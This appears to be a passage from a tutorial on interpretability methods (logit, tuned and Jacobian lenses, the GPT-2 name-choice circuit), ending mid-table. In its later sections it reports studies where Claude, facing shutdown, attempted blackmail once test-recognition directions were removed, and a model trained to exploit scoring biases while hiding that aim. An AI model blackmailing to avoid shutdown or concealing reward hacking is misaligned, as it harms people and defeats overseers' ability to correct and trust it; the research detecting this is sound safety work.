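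The stripe also doesn't show the OV circuit. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of a model back to the training examples that shaped them. It found that a score based on prefix matching alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction than a score that covered the whole head.

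A head can have a high prefix-matching score and still make little measurable difference to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, each of which had a head with a score of at least 0.869. The researchers removed the top-scoring head from a model and compared the effect on a copying task with that of removing each of 24 random heads. The top head clearly mattered in three models, two from the Pythia family and one from OPT. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or statistically insignificant. Other induction heads may have done the same copying there, and removing a single head can't rule that out. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

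## Decoding the middle layers: does Llama 2 translate through English?

Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but not what the residual stream holds at a given layer. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's stream, is a quick way to look. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. With the final normalisation included, the formula is

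lens probabilities at layer l = softmax(norm(stream after layer l) × unembedding)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the embedding, the head and the MLP add (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0) in turn. If we ignore normalisation, "John" leads "Mary" by 2 to 1 after the embedding, but "Mary" leads by 5 to 2 after the head and by 6 to 4 after the MLP. The lens therefore gives a running total of the direct contributions up to the layer where it is applied. Like direct logit attribution, it leaves out any effect a component has through later components.

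Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, a 48-layer model, with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and from about the middle the top guess was often close to the final one. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive".

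In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". The word topped the lens's ranking only in the last few layers. Earlier layers must have carried the information needed to retrieve it, but in a form the lens did not reveal.

### Why a middle layer can make sense

The lens depends on all layers using the same coordinates, so that the direction for "trumpet" at the end also stands for "trumpet" halfway through. The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee this. Nostalgebraist imagines a model in which each layer first rotates the vector it receives. Such a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the unembedding would produce gibberish from every layer except the last.

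Two facts about transformers make this assumption reasonable. Every layer adds to the same stream, so it is simplest for the coordinates to stay the same from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the squares of four changes of size 1 add up to 4, while the square of one change of size 4 is 16. The stream therefore tends to move gradually towards its final value.

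In the Miles Davis example from Northeastern University's course, "jazz" comes up before "trumpet" because at one layer the residual stream had a larger dot product with "jazz" than with any other token. The lens doesn't show whether a later layer used this to arrive at "trumpet", so the example isn't enough to conclude that the model thought of jazz and then narrowed it down to an instrument.

### French to Chinese

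In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens to investigate the popular belief that chatbots think in English and translate at the last moment. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up about 90% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stops where its translation should begin. The right answer is 花, "flower". The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They applied the lens after every layer at the last position of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". They called these the probabilities of Chinese and English, although the two need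 not add up to 1.

For other languages, where a word may take several tokens, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. They dropped words, such as "photographier", that start with the same token as their English translation.

They averaged the results over 353 prompts that translated German, French or Russian words into Chinese. In the largest model, the 80 layers fell into three stretches:

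| Layers | Leading language | Uncertainty over the next token | Alignment with the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Neither | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to 30% |

An uncertainty of 14 bits is like choosing among 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, while one or two bits is like choosing among two to four. So the lens produces almost nothing useful for half the network, then suddenly produces the right word, but in English instead of the target language.

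The same order appeared in the smaller models and in translation into German, French and Russian. Mistral 7B, from a different developer, behaved like Llama 2. English also came first when the model had to fill in a missing word from its definition. The exception was a task that only required repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English.

### What the English words could mean

The model might translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. The later layers would then depend on the English word.

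Wendler and colleagues instead propose that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language. They think this form lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one because so much of the training data was English. Their evidence is the last column of the table, which measures how closely the stream lines up with the unembedding vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. The low figure in the middle layers means that most of the stream points in directions that hardly affect the logits. The lens can't decode those directions, but later layers can still use them. This is consistent with a concept space but doesn't prove that one exists, since the same directions could hold other information the model uses.

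The English words could also come from the unembedding, which was trained mostly on English text and so may turn almost any vector into English. A general bias toward English would raise "house" as much as "flower", so it can't explain why the right word appears. But once the stream encodes the concept of a flower, the bias could still determine which language's word for it scores highest. This effect would be hard to distinguish from the concept-space explanation, because a logit is the dot product of the stream and a token's unembedding vector, and either one could raise the English token's score.

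Tokenisation probably affects how strongly Llama 2 detours through English. In the repetition task, the detour was weakest for Chinese, where all the words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. But tokenisation can't be the whole cause, because translation into Chinese still showed a clear English phase when the source and target words were both single tokens.

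### Copying a concept between prompts

The lens only describes the states in a run. To test how those states affect the output, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B a source prompt for translating the German word for "book" into Italian and a target prompt for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, across 200 pairs of prompts like these.

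| Layer copied | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the state from an early layer does not change the output. From layer 12, the copied state contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not the word to translate, so the model produces "limone" (lemon). From about layer 17, it contains both. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept reaches the last position.

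In Wendler and colleagues' lens plots for the same model, English leads from about the middle layers until shortly before the end. The state at those layers already determines that the answer will be in another language, but the lens doesn't show this. Calling such a state "English" leaves out information that the rest of the model demonstrably uses.

Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the model has a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. They ran five prompts that translated the same word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into various languages, and averaged the states at the position of the word. They inserted this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the state for "lemon". The model translated the inserted concept into Chinese with a higher probability than when the state came from one prompt. If each state were tied to its own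 language, averaging should have made the concept harder to translate. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not increase the probability. The result held in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

This is strong evidence that the languages share a format for simple concepts, but weaker evidence that the format is neutral, because five such states would also average well if the model converted every word into something English-like. The words were also easy, mostly for things one can draw, and Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that exist in only one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

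### Models that learned mostly Chinese

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) began with a measurement that doesn't use the unembedding, so a biased decoder can't produce the result. They compared the residual stream at the end of each of 5,260 English sentences with the stream at the end of its professional Chinese translation, then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that did not match. The streams were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

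They then applied the lens to ordinary text. In Llama 3, on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed, and English text decoded to Chinese in the middle layers. So the language of the middle layers depends on the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-dominated models with models trained on much more Japanese, and found that the latter centred on Japanese.

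The reversal doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a model trained on Chinese could use Chinese as its working language, have concepts that lie near Chinese tokens, or have an unembedding biased towards Chinese.

Wu and colleagues also found the pattern outside human languages. When Llama 3 completed sums written in digits, the lens gave the English number word about the same probability as the digit until around layer 25. They report that changing the shared states using English predictably affects how the models process other kinds of input, which is evidence that the models use these states.

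### Steering with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the main case for English as a working language in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They let four models continue sentences freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, instead of asking for one particular word. Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat with the words for water, lake and sun. All three appeared in English in the middle layers, but the French words "du" and "le" did not.

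In 720 generated sentences per model, researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared among the decoded tokens. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than grammatical words did, at least in Llama and Aya. This is evidence against the decoder simply turning everything into English, though common grammatical words are also more likely to have their own tokens.

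For the causal test, Schut and colleagues steered the model toward each of 72 target words, using ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in every language. They computed a topic vector by subtracting the model's internal states for contrasting text from its states for text about the target word. As the model wrote, they added this vector and a second one that encouraged the desired output language. They counted a trial as a success if the resulting sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Topic vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the output language.

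Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work equally well. But the difference could also be due to training data. The models were trained on far more English than Dutch, so their states for English sentences may be a cleaner sample of the same concept. The vectors from different languages were also fairly similar, as one would expect if the concept is shared. Schut and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues' steering experiments found English only about as good as the target language or slightly better.

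They also suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since answering a prompt that has one right answer is quite different from writing freely. A model could also encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it generates text.

This evidence suggests that Llama 2 has representations of simple concepts that are shared across languages but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. None of the results described here shows that it needs the word "flower" to translate "fleur" into 花. A more direct test would remove the direction for "flower" from the middle layers and check whether the model still produces 花. The result could still be hard to interpret, because the direction for the word probably overlaps with the directions that encode the concept.

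### The tuned lens

The plain lens works well on GPT-2 but fails on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found nothing interpretable before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the most recent input word, not a prediction of the next one.

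They identify two causes. Stopping early amounts to a zero ablation of all later layers, so the unembedding may receive a vector unlike any it normally handles. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding may decode an early state incorrectly.

The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(A_l x + b_l)

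Each layer l has its own matrix A_l and constant b_l. The matrix converts that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the constant stands in for what later layers add on average. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, not the language model. They start as a map that changes nothing, and training brings the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. The target is this output, even when it is wrong, rather than the actual next word. This removes one reason the decoder might learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

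The tuned lens predicted text better than the plain lens at every layer and was less biased. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the plain lens was so biased towards some tokens that its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differed by 0.0068 bits. When they removed the directions that most affected the tuned lens, the model's own output also tended to change a lot, so the lens relies at least partly on features the model uses.

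This also weakens one of Wu and colleagues' findings. They saw no clear middle language in BLOOM, whose training data was fairly balanced, and mostly decoded symbols with no obvious meaning. The plain lens is known to work badly on BLOOM, so it may have caused that result. The similarity between BLOOM's states for translated sentences doesn't depend on the lens, so this problem doesn't affect it.

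### What a trained decoder can hide

Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because it could hide the detour through English that they were looking for. For a French-to-Chinese prompt, the lens is trained to predict the final answer, 花. If the middle layers held the English word "flower" and later layers always turned it into 花, a good tuned lens would learn the same conversion and output 花 at the middle layers.

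In general, a trained decoder shows what one can predict from a state. Suppose a middle layer holds the concept of a flower and, separately, the instruction to answer in Chinese, and the model combines them only ten layers later. If the tuned lens's matrix can combine them well enough, the lens may show 花 ten layers too early, and a reader would place the translation in the wrong layer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens of July 2026 is a more recent attempt at a better decoder.

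Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) measured how much the choice of decoder matters in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* They compared the plain lens and the tuned lens with a third method that uses no decoder. This method fits a cluster to each language's states at each layer, then calculates which cluster a new state most likely belongs to. They applied all three methods to the same states, taken from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they processed exam questions in ten languages other than English.

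The plain lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the clusters did, both of which favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially wide in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In two model families with public snapshots from training, the clusters and the lens seldom indicated the same language at any stage.

Each method's results lean the way you would expect from how it was built. The plain lens uses an unembedding trained mostly on English, the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final output, and the clusters come from the model's states while it read each language. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method, if any, best reflects the computation, because nobody knows the right answer and they ran no interventions.

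But models differ even when the method stays the same. On translation prompts with known answers, English competed strongly in Llama 2 7B, less in Aya 23 8B and least in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. Using one lens to compare models is therefore safer than claiming that any single model works in a particular language. *OpenSeal* (2026) makes such a comparison on a Chinese fill-in task. It found an English phase around layer 24 throughout the training of two 7-billion-parameter models, with generally lower English probabilities in the one trained on more varied multilingual data.

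Other recent papers are similarly cautious about the lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose a script, uses it only on the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could sort decoded tokens only into English and non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

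*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) checked the lens against patching on the same prompts. In a comparison between English and Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of common English grammatical words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In a comparison between English and Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching located the changes at about the same layers. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and the Latin alphabet, and commits to the requested language later. Because patching changes the model's computation, this agreement supports an English phase better than a lens plot alone, at least in the model tested.

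## The Jacobian lens and unspoken words in Claude

The logit lens can misread earlier layers, and the tuned lens can skip ahead to the answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published the Jacobian lens, a decoder meant to avoid both problems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to look for words that Claude models were ready to say but did not write. They then altered the states behind the decoded words to test whether the models' answers depended on them.

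### From a small nudge to a list of words

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In a model whose residual stream has only two entries, raising the first entry by 0.01 after a middle layer might raise the first entry of the final stream by 0.02 and lower the second by 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 gives rates of 2 and −1, which form the first column of the Jacobian. A small change to the second entry gives the second column, say 0 and 1. We can then use the table to predict the effect of any other small change.

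The lens takes three steps to build and use:

1. The researchers run the model on a text of 128 tokens. For each layer and position, they calculate the Jacobian from the stream there to the final stream at the same position and at every later one. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives these rates without any actual nudging.
2. They average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data. This leaves one matrix, J_l, for each layer l.
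3. To decode a state x from layer l, they multiply it by J_l, then apply the usual normalisation and unembedding.

In symbols, with t for the position of the nudge and t′ for the position where its effect appears:

J_l = average over texts and over t ≤ t′ of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream after layer l at t)

Jacobian lens(x) = logit lens(J_l x)

In the two-entry model, the matrix turns the state (1, 1) into (2, 0). The unembedding directions are still (1, 2) for "Mary" and (2, 0) for "John". The logit lens uses the original state and gives "Mary" 3 and "John" 2. The Jacobian lens gives "Mary" 2 and "John" 4, because it accounts for what later layers usually do to such a state.

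Averaging across texts separates a general readiness to output a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the logit of "spider" at a rate of 2 in every text. In one text, which includes a question about how many legs the animal has, the nudge also raises "eight" at a rate of 6. Judged by that text alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight". If the other 999 texts don't involve legs and the nudge has no effect on "eight" in them, the average rate is still 2 for "spider" but only 0.006 for "eight".

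Including later positions helps the lens find words that the model is unlikely to say next. Neel Nanda gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at the position of "Jordan", though the word may not be useful until much later in the text.

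### Counting to five

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens decoded "counting", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. Words such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the lens decoded the next token instead.

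"Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the output, so the states seem to carry information about progress that isn't in the text. The words about introspection are weaker evidence. The prompt had already raised the subject, and in another of the team's experiments, mentioning a concept alone brought it to the top of the readout on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept added little. The researchers also chose which words to track in the demonstration. The readout doesn't show that the model was examining its own states, or that it needed "halfway" in order to count.

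### The readouts layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's depth as a percentage, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens differs most from the logit lens just before the middle:

| Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise |
| 38–58 | Begins to show intermediate steps | Mostly noise |
| 62–92 | Shows intermediate steps | Increasingly shows the same steps |
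| Last few | Next token | Next token |

One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also decoded "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens skipped ahead to the answer, giving "red" from layer 38 onward. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because of this kind of skipping.

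The researchers also put together six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate word in advance. The Jacobian lens found this word more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that combine two facts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the researchers consider an advantage.

A sharper difference appeared in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem, the Jacobian lens often ranked "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 tokens at the start of the response. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had it. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for, which an auditor usually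 wouldn't.

### Swapping one word for another

To test whether a decoded word matters, the researchers used the lens in reverse, going from a token to a direction in the stream. If u is the token's unembedding vector, its lens direction at layer l is J_lᵀ u. To swap two tokens, they measured how much of the stream lay along each token's lens direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the stream alone. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

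For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the lens decoded "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant" at every position, the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

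Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another control tested whether the lens directions have a special role or are just one of many ways to change the concept. The researchers built a representation of each middle step without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the same concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They split this representation into the part that a sum of 25 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of its variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

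| What was swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The words' own lens directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their normal values | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers turning it back into the lens directions. This is strong evidence that Claude's answers to such questions depend on directions the lens can find, even though those directions make up a small part of the representation.

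Another swap gives some evidence on whether models translate through English. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The middle layers decoded to the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these two English words for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". This is close to the test that was missing for Llama 2 and "flower", but it is a single example, and the directions for the words may again overlap with those for the concepts.

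Swaps also fail often. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four different questions, including the country's capital and its currency. The full test covered sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised the number of successes to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The model may process small numbers in a different way, or it may represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

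### Words the model does not use

A word can appear in the lens's readout without affecting the model's performance on a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named the language as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, but the swap affected only the tasks that required the model to name the language or reason from it.

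A model can also have information that the readout doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, number words were almost absent from the readout, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

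### Removing words

In a test from Anthropic's earlier safety research, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens decoded "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the lens directions for 28 tokens connected with tests and invented scenarios, then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

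The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. General disruption may explain part of the change, because the comparison was with untouched runs. But the model's reasoning also changed in the expected way, and it began treating the shutdown as real. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its apparent recognition of the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour here.

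In a broader experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to say, so that they would not simply delete its answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Translation performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep every intermediate result internally.

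The researchers describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the others as requiring flexible reasoning. They admit they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, so the distinction mostly describes their results so far.

### What the lens misses

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens appears in pieces, if at all. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The researchers tried a variant that, for each of about 12,700 common words, averages the states found just before that word. It decoded "photosynthesis" where the original gave only "phot", but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

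Even a clear list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the model relates them. Other lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they reflect noise or meaningful states.

In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readouts are noisy. The model may not have formed any concepts it could put into words yet, or the lens may be unable to read them. J_l is also a linear average, used in place of everything the remaining layers would do with this particular text. Nanda expects its errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and steering more strongly along it also amplifies the error.

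The lens also covers little of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that a small number of lens directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they explain no more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. A single word can activate several related directions, so these are not 25 separate ideas. After "shark" alone, for example, the readout included "whale" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any one point, and only one or two in a single layer.

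### Commentaries and replications

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues see a functional resemblance between this workspace and the J-space but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Four other commentators, including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, note that the paper doesn't identify separate specialised modules in Claude, which makes it less clear what global broadcasting would mean there.

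Nanda leaves that comparison aside. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing, though he already suspected that models had one. He expects the lens to help auditors form hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public. Anthropic released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, reports a small test on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" in later layers. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. This reproduces the earlier readout in a much smaller model, though one prompt can't show how often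 it happens.

Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a qualification about two-step questions. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might reach Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. Swapping the country and swapping the capital should then work about equally well. In Claude, swapping the country worked better in the layers where one would expect it to, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined. For those prompts, a successful swap shows that the answer depends on the direction for "France", but not that the model identified the country first.

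## Choosing the right name: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Swapping lens directions can show that an answer depends on a concept, but not which components supplied or used the concept. Finding those components requires tracing a behaviour through the model. In the best-known attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They explained the model's choice of name by a circuit of 26 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

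### The task and its measure

The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names, places and objects that are each a single token. The two names at the start can come in either order, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first one.

The main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. The two accuracy figures are compatible if the lower one counts an answer as correct only when the right name is more likely than every other token.

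The researchers paired each prompt with one that had the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, the second prompt has no single right answer. Both prompts call for a name, so comparing them can reveal the components that choose between names but not the ones that make the model output a name at all.

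### Finding the heads that write the answer

A student can start by applying direct logit attribution to each head at the last position. Wang and colleagues used a patching version. They replaced one head's output with that head's output on the three-name prompt and kept all other heads fixed, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLPs.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contribute most to choosing the right name. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, make the model less likely to choose the right name.

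The attention patterns show that, from the last position, the three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggests that they copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

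This explains how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The cause is in earlier layers, so the name movers' attention patterns can't show it.

### Activation patching with numbers

A student can look for earlier causes with activation patching, which compares three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses an altered one, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The patched run also uses the altered prompt, but the student replaces one value, such as the output of one head, with its value from the clean run.

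The student always measures "Mary" minus "John", even though "John" is the right answer to the altered prompt. Suppose the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The normalised score is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6

so this head's output restores 60% of the difference between the prompts. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. Repeating the patched run for all 144 heads gives a 12-by-12 grid of scores.

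The choice of altered prompt determines what the grid can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for a clean prompt with the names "John and Mary … John":

| Names in the altered prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary | Its identity, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name repeats at all |
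| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything that depends on the names |

They recommend narrow changes like the first three for exploring, because these help identify what each component tracks. The last is better for confirming a finished circuit, since it varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda measured how much the choice of altered prompt matters. Patching single heads revealed at most one of the three name movers when they changed only the second "John", but nearly every variant of the method revealed all three when they changed the first two names instead. A student who tried only one kind of altered prompt could easily miss the heads that write the answer.

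Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to a name's embedding. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a replacement name is available. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one, a split that ordinary prompts don't produce. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data, which disrupts the mechanism under study.

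### Path patching and the heads that steer

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every component that comes later. If patching head 8.6 changes the answer, the head might be steering the name movers, or it might be acting on the logits in some other way. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sending head to a receiving one:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save the output of every head.
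2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Record the query that the receiver, say a name mover, would now compute. No other head can react, so the sender's influence reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded query in place, and let everything after the receiver run normally.

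A large drop in the logit difference means the answer depends on this connection. The researchers tested the name movers' queries first. They expected the keys at "Mary" to hold little task-specific information, because the name comes early in the sentence.

Four heads had a strong effect through the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From the last position, they put about half their attention (0.51) on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they reduce attention to the subject (S) of the sentence.

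To find out what these heads write, the researchers patched in their outputs from prompts with changed names or positions. "Reversed" in this table means that the information pointed to "Mary" instead of "John" as the name to avoid:

| Which name to avoid | Position information intact | Position information reversed |
|---|---|---|
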